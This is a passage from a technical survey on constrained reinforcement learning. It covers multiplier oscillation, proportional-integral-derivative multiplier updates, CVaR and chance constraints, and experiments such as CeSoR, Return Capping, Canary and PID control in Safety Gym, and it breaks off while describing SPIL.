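The older alternative is a quadratic penalty, which adds (c/2)v² to the Lagrangian and leaves the multiplier's update unchanged. The penalty's gradient is cb²θ, which pulls θ towards zero in proportion to its distance from the limit. Differentiating as before gives a damping of a + cb². In this linear case, the two methods have exactly the same effect if β = c.

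Critical damping requires a + βb² = 2b√α, so β = (2b√α − a)/b², which is 1.8 in the example. Sohrabi and colleagues also derive this formula. The table uses the same starting point as before, with λ = 0 and the policy at its limit, for several values of β or c.

| β or c | Damping ratio | Peak violation | Next swing below the limit | Time to stay within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 37 |
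| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.37 | none | 5.6 |
| 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.18 | none | 11.5 |

Slowing the multiplier to α = 0.01 also gives critical damping, but the peak violation is ten times as large and settling takes about fifteen times as long. At β = 4.8, the peak is even lower but the return is slower, because the current violation supplies most of the penalty and the running sum takes longer to reach its correct value.

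Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient methods, adds a fraction of the last change to the next one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that positive momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a negative proportional term acting on a smoothed violation. For example, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 with a step size of 0.01 corresponds to an integral strength of 0.1 and a proportional strength of −0.9. Because the proportional term has the wrong sign, the multiplier rises faster when the violation is already shrinking, which increases the overshoot.

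### Curved constraints

The quadratic penalty and the proportional term seem to part ways when the constraint is curved. For the penalty, Stooke and colleagues give a damping matrix of

A + c∇v∇vᵀ + cv∇²v

and for the proportional term,

A + β∇v∇vᵀ

The extra term, cv∇²v, adds damping when the cost is above the limit and the constraint curves upwards, but removes damping if only one of these conditions is reversed. The proportional term does not introduce this extra term, which Stooke and colleagues count as an advantage.

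The difference is mostly notation. A contains λ∇²v, and with a proportional term λ already includes βv, so A includes the same extra term, βv∇²v. Suppose the violation is 2, the constraint's curvature is 0.5 and c = β = 1.8. The penalty's extra term is 1.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. The proportional term raises λ by 1.8 × 2 = 3.6, which raises A by 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the equivalence for discrete updates. With an equality constraint, c = β and matching starting values, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies, however curved the constraint is. The result holds for Adam and any other optimiser that uses only gradients.

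The two methods differ when the proof's conditions fail. The proof requires exactly one policy update per multiplier update, so it does not cover Stooke and colleagues' implementation, which makes several. With several policy updates, the penalty changes with the violation at each one, whereas the proportional term stays fixed until the next multiplier update. Optimisers that use second derivatives also break the equivalence, because the penalty adds curvature that affects their updates. With inequality constraints, the two methods clip negative values at different points, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that both still converge to the same solutions from nearby starting points, provided that λ is positive at the solution for every constraint that is exactly at its limit.

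The same paper explains a second benefit of the added damping. Neural network training is not convex, so A may be negative in some directions, and plain dual ascent can then move away from a valid solution. If a were −0.2 in the example, the swings would grow, but a proportional term of 0.5 would raise the damping to 0.3 and they would die out. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that a large enough β makes every well-behaved local solution stable and removes the oscillation near it. The required β depends on the solution, which is unknown before training. Too large a β makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions need much smaller steps than others. In the table's last row, one part of the motion decays 23 times as fast as the other.

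### Derivative terms

A derivative term of strength γ adds γ dv/dt to the multiplier. It raises the penalty while the violation is growing, even if the cost is still below its limit. The one-parameter equation becomes

(1 + γb²) d²θ/dt² + a dθ/dt + αb²θ = 0

In the spring analogy, the derivative term adds mass but no friction. With γ = 3, the mass is four times as large, so the cycle takes twice as long and the damping ratio halves from 0.1 to 0.05. A derivative term alone therefore makes an existing oscillation last longer. If the loop also has a proportional term, critical damping needs β = 3.8 instead of 1.8.

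The derivative term helps during the first approach to the limit. In the example without this term, λ starts at 0 and reward moves θ upwards at a speed of 1. With γ = 3, the term responds to the movement and holds λ at 0.75 before any violation has accumulated, which reduces the initial speed to 0.25. The violation then peaks at 0.46 instead of 0.86. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm counts only increases in cost, so the term slows a rise but not a fall. For curved constraints, their derivation contains a further force that depends on the curvature and the square of the speed. They describe this force as predictive but possibly unstable.

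### Slow recovery under tight chance constraints

In the oscillator model, the multiplier can fall as quickly as it rises, but Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) observed in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* that it cannot do so under a tight chance constraint. With a permitted failure probability of ε, the violation can be as large as 1 − ε, while the slack is at most ε, even for a perfectly safe policy.

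Suppose the required probability of a safe run is 0.999 and the initial policy achieves 0.5. Each update adds 0.499 to the running sum, so ten updates add 4.99. If the policy then becomes perfectly safe, the sum falls by only 0.001 per update and takes 4,990 updates to return to zero. With a looser limit, the sum returns to zero much faster.

| Required safe probability | Added by ten updates at 0.5 | Updates needed to remove it |
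|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 490 |
| 0.999 | 4.99 | 4,990 |

The sum may not need to fall to zero, because the correct multiplier is usually positive. But at ε = 0.001, removing an excess of only 2 takes 2,000 updates even if the policy never fails. If it fails with probability 0.0009, the slack is 0.0001 and recovery takes ten times as long. Until the excess is gone, training gives safety too much weight relative to reward. A few bad iterations early in training can therefore keep the policy too conservative for a long time.

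Changing the multiplier's step size does not alter these counts for a given history of violations, because it scales the rise and the fall equally. A proportional term cannot cancel the excess either, because with perfect safety it lowers λ by at most βε, which is 0.01 even for β = 10. It can help only indirectly, by ending the initial violation sooner so that less excess accumulates. Peng and colleagues instead slow or stop the running sum while the violation is large, a technique called integral separation.

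Another remedy, which Sohrabi and colleagues call dual restarts, sets λ to zero as soon as the constraint has slack. They warn that a noisy estimate can show slack that isn't there. This is a serious problem for tail constraints. In the earlier example of a policy that failed twice as often as permitted, 61% of batches contained no failures, so restarts would remove the penalty in most iterations.

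CVaR constraints have a similar asymmetry, but its size depends on the costs. If costs are never negative, the slack cannot exceed d. With d = 10 and a CVaR of 100, ten updates add 900 to the running sum, and removing it takes at least 90 updates. Recovery is slowest when d is small compared with the costs of an unsafe policy.

### Sampling noise in the multiplier

The running sum averages out some of the noise in the violation estimates, but proportional and derivative terms pass it directly to the multiplier. In the earlier CVaR example, the standard error of the violation was 4.4 units of cost. An error of that size changes λ by 0.044 through an integral term of strength 0.01 per update, and by 4.4 through a proportional term of strength 1. A derivative term that compares two independent batches contains the errors of both, so its standard error is about 6.2 times its strength. Sohrabi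 and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they trained a classifier under fairness constraints, and removed it by smoothing the proportional term.

Smoothing adds delay. A moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update cuts independent noise to 16% of its original size, but the measurements in it are 19 updates old on average. If the delayed estimate also feeds the running sum, a delay of T units of time reduces the damping by about αb²T. In the example, a delay of 0.2 cancels the original friction. A slower multiplier also averages over more batches, but it allows the long violations described above.

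### What convergence proofs guarantee

Chow and colleagues prove that their training loop converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem as the number of iterations goes to infinity. They extend the result to chance constraints. The theorem assumes that runs have a bounded length, that action probabilities change smoothly with θ and that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. It also restricts the step sizes:

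- The sum of each sequence of step sizes must be infinite, so that θ, η and λ can travel any distance they need to.
- The sum of the squared step sizes must be finite, so that sampling noise averages out.
- The multiplier's step size must become negligible compared with the policy's, and the policy's compared with that of the threshold η.

Because λ moves slowest, the proof can treat it as constant while the policy settles, and treat the policy as settled whenever λ moves. This removes the lag that causes the oscillation, but only in the limit. The theorem requires no minimum batch size, so it holds even with a single run per batch. Noise affects how long convergence takes, which the theorem does not bound.

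All three conditions hold if the step sizes at iteration k are k^(−0.6) for η, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's is then about 25% at iteration 1,000 and 6% at iteration one million. In the one-parameter example, the oscillation stops only when this ratio falls below 1%, which takes ten billion iterations. A smaller initial step size for the multiplier would stop the oscillation sooner but prolong the early violations. Stooke and colleagues also note that when a convergence proof requires a slow multiplier, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

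Shrinking steps also make the recovery from overshoot much slower. With ε = 0.001 and a perfectly safe policy, the multiplier falls by 0.001/k at iteration k. A total reduction of 0.01 then requires the iteration count to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the recovery starts at iteration 1,000, it ends at about iteration 22 million. The theorem still holds, but it covers only where training ends, not the violations or conservatism along the way. It also does not apply to the default settings that Baelde lists, because their constant step sizes do not have a finite sum of squares and they make the multiplier change faster than the policy.

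## Simulation experiments on reducing tail-gradient variance

Noise in the tail estimate disturbs both the policy and the multiplier, so a less noisy estimate would help both. But most experiments on reducing this noise involve no cost limit or multiplier. In the tests of CeSoR, the mixture policy, Return Capping and quantile gradients, the learner only maximises the CVaR of its reward, which is the average return over the worst fraction ε of runs. The usual baseline is the gradient estimate of Tamar and colleagues, which uses only those runs. Canary does enforce a chance constraint, and its experiments compare it with a Lagrangian method.

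### Sampling risky conditions more often

The CeSoR algorithm of Greenberg and colleagues samples dangerous conditions more often. It draws the conditions, such as how other drivers behave, from a distribution with adjustable parameters. It tunes these parameters with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events:

1. Draw 80% of the conditions in a batch from the adjusted distribution and 20% from the original one.
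2. Run the policy under these conditions and pick out the runs with the worst returns.
3. Refit the adjusted distribution to the conditions of those runs, so that the next batch contains more conditions like them.

Greenberg and colleagues use importance weights to correct the gradient estimate for the changed sampling, and keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. They retain some runs under the original conditions because the conditions that are dangerous for the policy may change as it trains.

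CeSoR also starts with a tail fraction of 1, which includes every run, and lowers it steadily to ε over the first 80% of training. The wide tail lets the policy learn from successful runs early on and avoids the flat tails that make a CVaR gradient vanish.

In the guarded maze described earlier, with ε = 0.05, CeSoR learned the long, safe route and the standard CVaR gradient did not. Both parts of the method were necessary. With risky sampling alone, training failed as it did with the standard gradient. With the gradual tail fraction alone, the agent learned to reach the target but preferred the short, guarded route.

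In a driving task that tests the sampling at ε = 0.01, the agent's car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader chooses a new action 20 times per run and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so only about 4% of runs include a hard brake. The worst 1% of a 400-run batch is just four runs. The standard CVaR gradient produced a policy with a worse CVaR than one trained only for average reward. CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its policy stayed farther from the leader and avoided the rare collisions of the average-reward policy. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the policy trained with the standard CVaR gradient kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR's policy kept five and added more when demand surged.

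The sampler can help only while the conditions affect the outcome. Once the maze policy avoids the guard, the guard's behaviour no longer matters, and the sampler drifts back to the original distribution. CeSoR also estimates the tail threshold using only the runs under the original conditions. The driving task has 80 such runs per batch, so on average fewer than one belongs to the worst 1%.

### Combining ordinary and cautious policies

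The method of Luo and colleagues needs no control over the environment. It changes the form of the policy instead, making it a mixture of two parts:

π(a | s) = w(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π₀(a | s)

Here π₀ is a risk-neutral policy, trained for average reward, and π₁ is an adjustable policy. The weight w(s), between 0 and 1, is the probability of following π₁ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains only π₁ and w. The risk-neutral policy learns from all stored runs through implicit Q-learning. It also leads the agent to higher returns, which makes a flat tail less likely.

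The method relies on caution being needed in only some states. In Luo and colleagues' maze, the safe route and the short route require different moves only near the start. After training, w was high there and low elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues tested the mixture on five tasks, repeating the training with ten random seeds for each. They used tail fractions of 0.1 or 0.2 and batches of 15 to 50 runs, so the standard CVaR gradient used only three to six tail runs per batch. The standard gradient failed in the maze, whereas the mixture learned the safe route. However, they gave the mixture the best risk-neutral policy in advance for the maze, while in the other four tasks it learned π₀ during training. Two of these four tasks use simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, and add noise to the reward when the robot goes too far in one direction. The standard gradient left both robots near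 their starting point, while the mixture moved them away from the noisy region.

The mixture did less well when the cautious and risk-neutral policies conflicted. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, in which landing on the right earns a very noisy bonus that averages 70. The best risk-neutral policy lands on the right, and the best CVaR policy lands on the left. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

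### Capping good returns

Return Capping keeps every run but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 10, returns of 12 and 40 both count as 10, while a return of −5 remains −5. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR.

That VaR is unknown before training, so the algorithm moves the cap part of the way towards the VaR of each new batch and keeps it at or above a chosen floor. A natural floor is slightly above the return from doing nothing, since a useful risk-averse policy should do better than that.

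Using every run does not, by itself, add information about the tail. For a return R and a cap c, scores average to zero over all runs, so

E[ g(τ) min(R, c) ] = −E[ g(τ) (c − R)⁺ ]

The right-hand side contains only runs below the cap. If the cap c equals the current policy's VaR, the right-hand side equals ε times the ordinary CVaR gradient. The improvement must therefore have other causes. Early in training, the floor can hold the cap above the policy's current VaR, so the share of runs below the cap is much larger than ε. That share drops back to ε as the policy approaches the optimum. The method also trains a critic on all runs, which helps identify the actions that led to bad outcomes.

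Mead and colleagues compared Return Capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, a stronger baseline they built by applying proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the worst ε of runs. PPO is a widely used algorithm that limits the size of policy updates. In a continuous version of the guarded maze, with ε = 0.05, all six Return Capping seeds found the safe route, compared with two of the six CVaR-PPO seeds. None of the six standard-gradient seeds reached the target. In a discrete version, Return Capping and CVaR-PPO both found the safe route every time, but CVaR-PPO needed about twice as many steps. In a simulated road network, these two methods performed about equally, except that two of the eight CVaR-PPO seeds failed to reach the destination.

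The choice of floor strongly affected results in the mazes. Setting it to the VaR of the best CVaR policy, as in the proof, gave poor results because the agent settled on the short route before it found the long one. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing floor was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead, which required an extra 400,000 training steps.

### Learning the quantiles of the tail

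CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the tail. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this fact to write the objective as a weighted sum:

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (average of the β-quantile for β between 0 and ε)

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω does not change the objective, but they lead to different gradient estimates. The quantiles of a state's future return depend on those of the next state, much as average returns do, so a critic can learn them from every step of every run.

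At the start of each run, the algorithm picks a random quantile level in the tail and uses the critic's value for it as a target return. After each step, it subtracts the reward received and finds the next state's quantile that matches the remainder. If the target is −20 and the first step earns −1, the remaining target is −19. The policy update then favours actions whose results exceed the target. The update therefore uses information from successful runs, which the standard CVaR gradient discards.

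Luo and Delage tested quantile gradients on a maze at ε = 0.1 and on Lunar Lander and a pendulum-balancing task at ε = 0.2. Each batch had 20 runs, so the tail contained two runs in the maze and four in the other tasks. Over ten seeds, quantile gradients learned the safe maze route quickly and reliably. In Lunar Lander, they achieved the highest CVaR and were the only method that came close to landing on the safe side every time. The mixture policy improved only slightly on the standard gradient.

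Return Capping earned high returns in all three tasks but did not consistently avoid the risky choice. In the maze, Luo and Delage set its cap to the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which had worked poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage also removed PPO's limit on policy changes from every method to make the comparison fairer. Return Capping might therefore have done better with its original settings.

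The quantile update has not been proven to converge from an arbitrary starting policy. Luo and Delage suggest reducing ω to zero over time, which would restore the standard gradient's convergence guarantee but also bring back its noise.

### From an objective to a constraint

Luo and colleagues point out that maximising CVaR and constraining it are different problems. The cost part of a constrained policy update needs the gradient of CVaR, which any of these methods could in principle supply. The multiplier update also needs an accurate value of CVaR, because it compares that value with a fixed limit d. A bias that barely changes the direction of learning can still put the estimated CVaR on the wrong side of the limit.

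CeSoR's weighted runs can estimate the value as well as the gradient, but its restriction on weights biases the value estimate. A condition that the sampler draws 20 times as often as normal should have a weight of 1/20. The restriction raises this to 1/5, so runs under that condition count four times as much as they should. If their costs are high, the measured CVaR is too high and the policy becomes more conservative than the limit requires.

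Gradually narrowing the tail fraction causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, one run in 100 has a cost of 100, so CVaR is 100 at ε = 0.01 but only 1 at a tail fraction of 1. With d = 10, a multiplier updated using the wide tail would fall as if the policy were 9 below the limit. The multiplier update must therefore use the target ε from the start, even if the policy update starts with a wider tail.

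The counterpart of Return Capping in a cost constraint is a fixed threshold η. CVaR is the minimum of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula over η, so the formula's value at any fixed η is at least as large as CVaR, and keeping that value within d guarantees that the CVaR constraint holds. For exponential costs with mean 1 and ε = 0.02, the VaR is 3.9 and the CVaR is 4.9. Lowering η from the VaR to 3 raises the share of runs that contribute from 2% to 5% and the formula's value from 4.9 to 5.5. In a batch of 500, the relative standard deviation of the average excess falls from 44% to 28%. But the excess makes up more of the formula's value, so the standard error of that value rises from 0.44 to 0.70. A low fixed threshold may therefore help the policy gradient but make the multiplier noisier.

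The benefit of the mixture policy may be smaller under a constraint, because the reward part of the update already uses every run. Quantile gradients apply more directly to the constrained problem, but if the multiplier also used the critic's estimates, any error in them would shift the effective limit. None of the four sets of experiments included a multiplier, so they provide no evidence on whether less noisy gradients reduce oscillation or overshoot.

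### Constraining the mean and variance of cost

Tangri and Calliess worked with a constraint from the start. Their Canary algorithm enforces Cantelli's bound on the mean and variance of the cost return.

The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which can't be divided directly into per-step costs. Canary therefore tracks the cost so far, y, and assigns each step with cost c a value of c² + 2yc. For example, step costs of 1, 2 and 3 give values of 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 36, the square of the total cost of 6. A critic can then learn the expected squared total cost in the usual way.

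Canary has no multiplier that accumulates from one iteration to the next. It builds on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which allows each update to change the policy only within a small trust region. Canary chooses one of three updates:

- If no policy in the region is predicted to have an average cost within d, it reduces the average cost as much as possible.
- If the average cost can be within d but the Cantelli bound cannot be satisfied, it moves as close to satisfying the bound as it can.
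- Otherwise, it maximises reward subject to both conditions.

Assuming accurate estimates, Tangri and Calliess bound how far an update of the last kind can violate the constraints. The bound grows as the discount factor for future costs approaches 1. Their experiments do not discount costs, so the formula gives no finite bound for them.

### Results on three tasks

The experiments use 30 seeds per method and ε = 0.02, and d denotes the cost limit. In EcoAnt (d = 150), a simulated four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and its cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal (d = 100), an agent moves towards a target and incurs costs in hazardous areas. In IcyLake (d = 5.5), an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile.

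Tangri and Calliess ran four baselines. CPO constrains the share of runs above d. CVaR-CPO uses the same kind of update with a CVaR constraint and a critic that predicts the distribution of costs. CPPO, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a CVaR constraint to PPO through a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO, which has no constraint, exceeded the limits in 69%, 51% and 31% of runs on the three tasks.

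The table gives averages over the second half of training. Fluctuation is the standard deviation of a seed's violation probability over that period, after subtracting the variation expected from finite samples. A seed counts as safe if its average violation probability is at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Fluctuation (percentage points) | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
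| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 0.14 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0.42 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 2.09 | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 1.68 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 0.61 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 3.10 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 2.22 | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 1.18 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 0.71 | 87% | 0.67 |
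| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 2.71 | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.93 |

The violation probability fluctuated about 15 times as much under CPPO as under Canary on EcoAnt, and nearly four times as much on the other tasks. This gap cannot be attributed to the estimator alone, because CPPO also uses a different constraint and a Lagrange multiplier. CPO and CVaR-CPO are closer comparisons because they share Canary's trust region and update settings. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, the violation probability fluctuated less under Canary than under either of them. On IcyLake, it fluctuated almost equally under Canary and CVaR-CPO, with a difference well within the standard errors.

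Tangri and Calliess also measured estimator noise directly on IcyLake. As ε shrank, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates grew, while that of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat. They had predicted this analytically for plain averages over complete runs, and they measured the same pattern for gradients that use a critic.

### Safety margin and estimator noise

Low noise explains only part of Canary's safety record. In two environments, the margin below the limit mattered more. On EcoAnt, CPO's violation probability fluctuated little but stayed near 3%, so no seed was safe. On IcyLake, the violation probabilities of Canary and CVaR-CPO fluctuated equally, but Canary had more safe seeds because its average was lower.

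Canary's margin comes largely from the strictness of Cantelli's bound. At ε = 0.02, the bound requires d to be seven standard deviations above the average cost. In the trained policies, the median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and no seed on either task satisfied the bound. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violations stay below 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. The policies met the chance constraint because the inequality is loose for their cost distributions.

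All methods used the same nominal ε, so the experiments do not show how CPO or CVaR-CPO would perform with a stricter target, such as 0.005. A stricter target would give them more margin but would also make their estimates noisier.

Canary's margin below the permitted violation probability reduces its reward. On EcoAnt, Canary earned 81 and CPO earned 203, although CPO exceeded the permitted probability by half. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many safe seeds as Canary and earned 6.4 to Canary's 4.0, but its standard error of 2.0 is too large to establish a real difference. In a separate IcyLake test with d = 15 and several values of ε, Canary's violation probability settled between a quarter and a half of the permitted level, compared with a tenth on EcoAnt.

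Tangri and Calliess reimplemented the three tasks and ran every baseline themselves. CPPO was the only method whose settings they chose by search, which should have favoured it. On IcyLake, all 12 settings they tried produced violation probabilities between 32% and 37%, even with the multiplier at its maximum. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable gradient. CVaR-CPO reached 2.0% on the same task with the same type of constraint, so the problem is how CPPO estimates or enforces the constraint. On EcoAnt, making CPPO's multiplier respond more strongly to the current violation helped at first, but the violation probability never fell below about twice the permitted level. Even stronger responses destabilised the multiplier and destroyed the reward.

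The choice of tasks also favours Canary. Tangri and Calliess chose cost limits that some policy could meet under the Cantelli bound, and costs are common in all three tasks. None of the tasks combines small everyday costs with a rare disaster, a combination that can remove the advantage of using the mean and variance.

### Learned cost distributions

Another way to use more of the data is to learn the whole distribution of future costs and calculate the tail from it. CVaR-CPO does this with a critic that predicts quantiles. WCSAC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes the cost return is normally distributed, so its mean and variance determine the tail.

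Assuming normal costs gives a much looser constraint than Cantelli's bound. At ε = 0.02, the CVaR of a normal distribution is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, while Cantelli's bound requires seven. If the real tail is heavier than normal, the estimate is too low. For exponential costs with mean 1, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 3.4, but the true value is 4.9, so a policy could appear to satisfy a limit of 4 while violating it.

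Tangri and Calliess did not run WCSAC, because it reuses old runs and their other methods do not. Instead, they checked its assumption that costs are normally distributed against their trained policies. On EcoAnt, the assumption implies a violation probability of about one in a billion, roughly two million times lower than the actual rate. On PointGoal, the implied probability is about 30,000 times too low. These errors are so large partly because the limits are five or six standard deviations above the mean. A method that assumes a normal distribution at ε = 0.02 would keep the mean much closer to the limit, where the error is usually smaller. With exponential costs, for example, a limit set for 2% violations under the normal assumption would be violated in 4.7% of runs.

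Predicting quantiles avoids assuming a normal distribution, but the critic still has to learn the extreme quantiles from few examples. CVaR-CPO's reliability varied greatly by task, with no safe seeds on EcoAnt and 87% safe seeds on PointGoal. Luo and colleagues tested two other methods with learned return distributions, and neither learned a reasonable Lunar Lander policy at ε = 0.1. They attribute this to how the methods choose actions, which does not generally maximise the CVaR of the total return even if the learned distribution is accurate.

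### Clipped policy updates

PPO can also limit the effect of a noisy gradient without improving the estimate. It compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. With the common clip range of 0.2, PPO stops pushing an action's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

Zeng and Dixit train their four-legged robot with this kind of clipping. It may help, since Mead and colleagues found that CVaR-PPO did better than the standard gradient in the continuous maze. But CVaR-PPO also has a critic and assigns credit to individual steps, so clipping may not explain the difference.

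Clipping makes an update smaller without correcting its direction, so if a batch contains two tail runs, the update still depends on whatever those two happened to have in common. An extreme run can also cause a large change in the penalty weight, because Zeng and Dixit clip only the policy update.

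## Experiments with proportional, integral and derivative multiplier updates

The oscillator model predicts that a proportional term will damp the multiplier's oscillations and that a derivative term will soften the first approach to the limit. It assumes exact measurements and smooth changes in the policy, whereas a neural network learns from noisy batches. Most experiments on these terms limit the average cost or do not involve reinforcement learning. The main exception is SPIL, which Peng and colleagues tested on chance constraints.

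### The PID update, line by line

Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier using three nonnegative constants, called gains: K_P, K_I and K_D. The running sum I and the previous cost both start at 0. After each batch, the algorithm measures the average cost return, c, and takes these steps:

1. Compute the violation: Δ ← c − d
2. Compute the increase in cost: D ← (c − c_prev)⁺
3. Update the running sum: I ← (I + Δ)⁺
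4. Set the multiplier: λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)⁺
5. Store the cost for the next iteration: c_prev ← c

Taking the positive part in step 3 keeps a long safe period from building up a negative sum, which would delay the penalty when costs rise again. Taking the positive part in step 4 prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward the policy for incurring costs. The violation Δ can be negative, so the proportional term lowers the penalty when there is slack. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is dual ascent with step size K_I.

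The table shows four iterations with d = 25, K_P = K_D = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, starting from a running sum of 100 and a previous cost of 25.

| Cost | Violation | Increase | Running sum | λ with PID | λ from the running sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 45 | 20 | 10 | 130 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 135 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 130 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The PID multiplier peaks when the cost does and falls by more than half when the cost drops to 30. The running sum is still rising at that point.

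Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smooth two of the terms. The proportional term uses a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each iteration. The derivative term uses one that keeps 90%, and measures the change over 15 iterations instead of one. The full rule therefore has six settings, while dual ascent has only a step size. *CSPO* (2026) describes the method as a baseline and mentions this extra tuning as its drawback.

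Noise also causes the derivative term in step 2 to add a penalty when the true cost is constant. If the measured change in cost is then normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of s, its positive part averages about 0.4s. In the earlier CVaR example, where s was 6.2 units of cost, the extra penalty would average 2.5K_D without smoothing. The running sum can compensate by settling at a lower value, but it cannot go below zero, so a large K_D could make the policy too conservative.

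A large multiplier also makes the policy's steps large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ:

(∇J − λ∇E[C]) / (1 + λ)

Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the weights are equal, and at λ = 99 reward has a weight of only 1%. An overshooting multiplier therefore no longer causes huge steps, but it can still nearly stop the policy from learning about reward. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the gradient for dual ascent too, so the rescaling does not explain the differences between the methods. They also trained separate critics for reward and cost, because λ may change too quickly for a single critic of the combined signal to stay accurate.

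### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around an arena and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. All the constraints limit expected cost.

On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, dual ascent made the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. A proportional gain of 1 and an integral gain (K_I) of 0.01 damped the oscillations at each of four limits from 50 to 200.

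A larger integral gain can also steady the cost. On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50 and no proportional term, the cost oscillations became shorter and smaller as K_I increased, and eventually disappeared, but returns fell at the highest gains. To explain the lower returns, Stooke and colleagues examined the cost weight λ/(1 + λ) on DoggoButton1. At K_I = 0.1, this weight jumped between its extremes, so the policy trained almost entirely on reward in some iterations and almost entirely on cost in others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the policy could learn about reward in every iteration.

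On DoggoGoal2, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 both reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Stooke and colleagues also summed the violations over all of training on four tasks. The proportional term reduced this total on every task for K_I below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated. Because the sweep covers so many values of K_I, a poorly chosen step size for dual ascent cannot explain the advantage. On DoggoGoal2, the proportional term also gave combinations of high reward and low total violation that dual ascent did not reach at any K_I.

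The derivative term removed the cost overshoot on DoggoButton1, both with and without a proportional term, and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two further tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit after five million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

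If every reward becomes ten times as large, the correct multiplier does too, so all the gains must also increase tenfold. Stooke and colleagues avoided this retuning by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J‖/‖∇E[C]‖. Training on PointGoal1 was then nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The technique would be fragile with a sampled tail gradient, because that gradient is zero in any batch without tail runs, which makes the ratio undefined.

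Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand and averaged four training runs per setting in the sweeps. Each iteration collected 13,312 steps, or about 13 complete runs of 1,000 steps. That is enough to estimate average cost roughly, but at ε = 0.02 only about one iteration in four would contain a tail run. The experiments therefore show that PID control works when the estimate of an average is moderately noisy, but not how well it works with the much noisier estimates of a tail constraint.

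### Integral separation under a chance constraint

SPIL stands for "separated proportional-integral Lagrangian". Peng and colleagues designed it to avoid the multiplier's slow recovery under a tight chance constraint. If q is the share of safe runs in a batch, the violation is Δ = (1 − ε) − q, and the update is

I ← (I + kΔ)⁺

λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I)⁺

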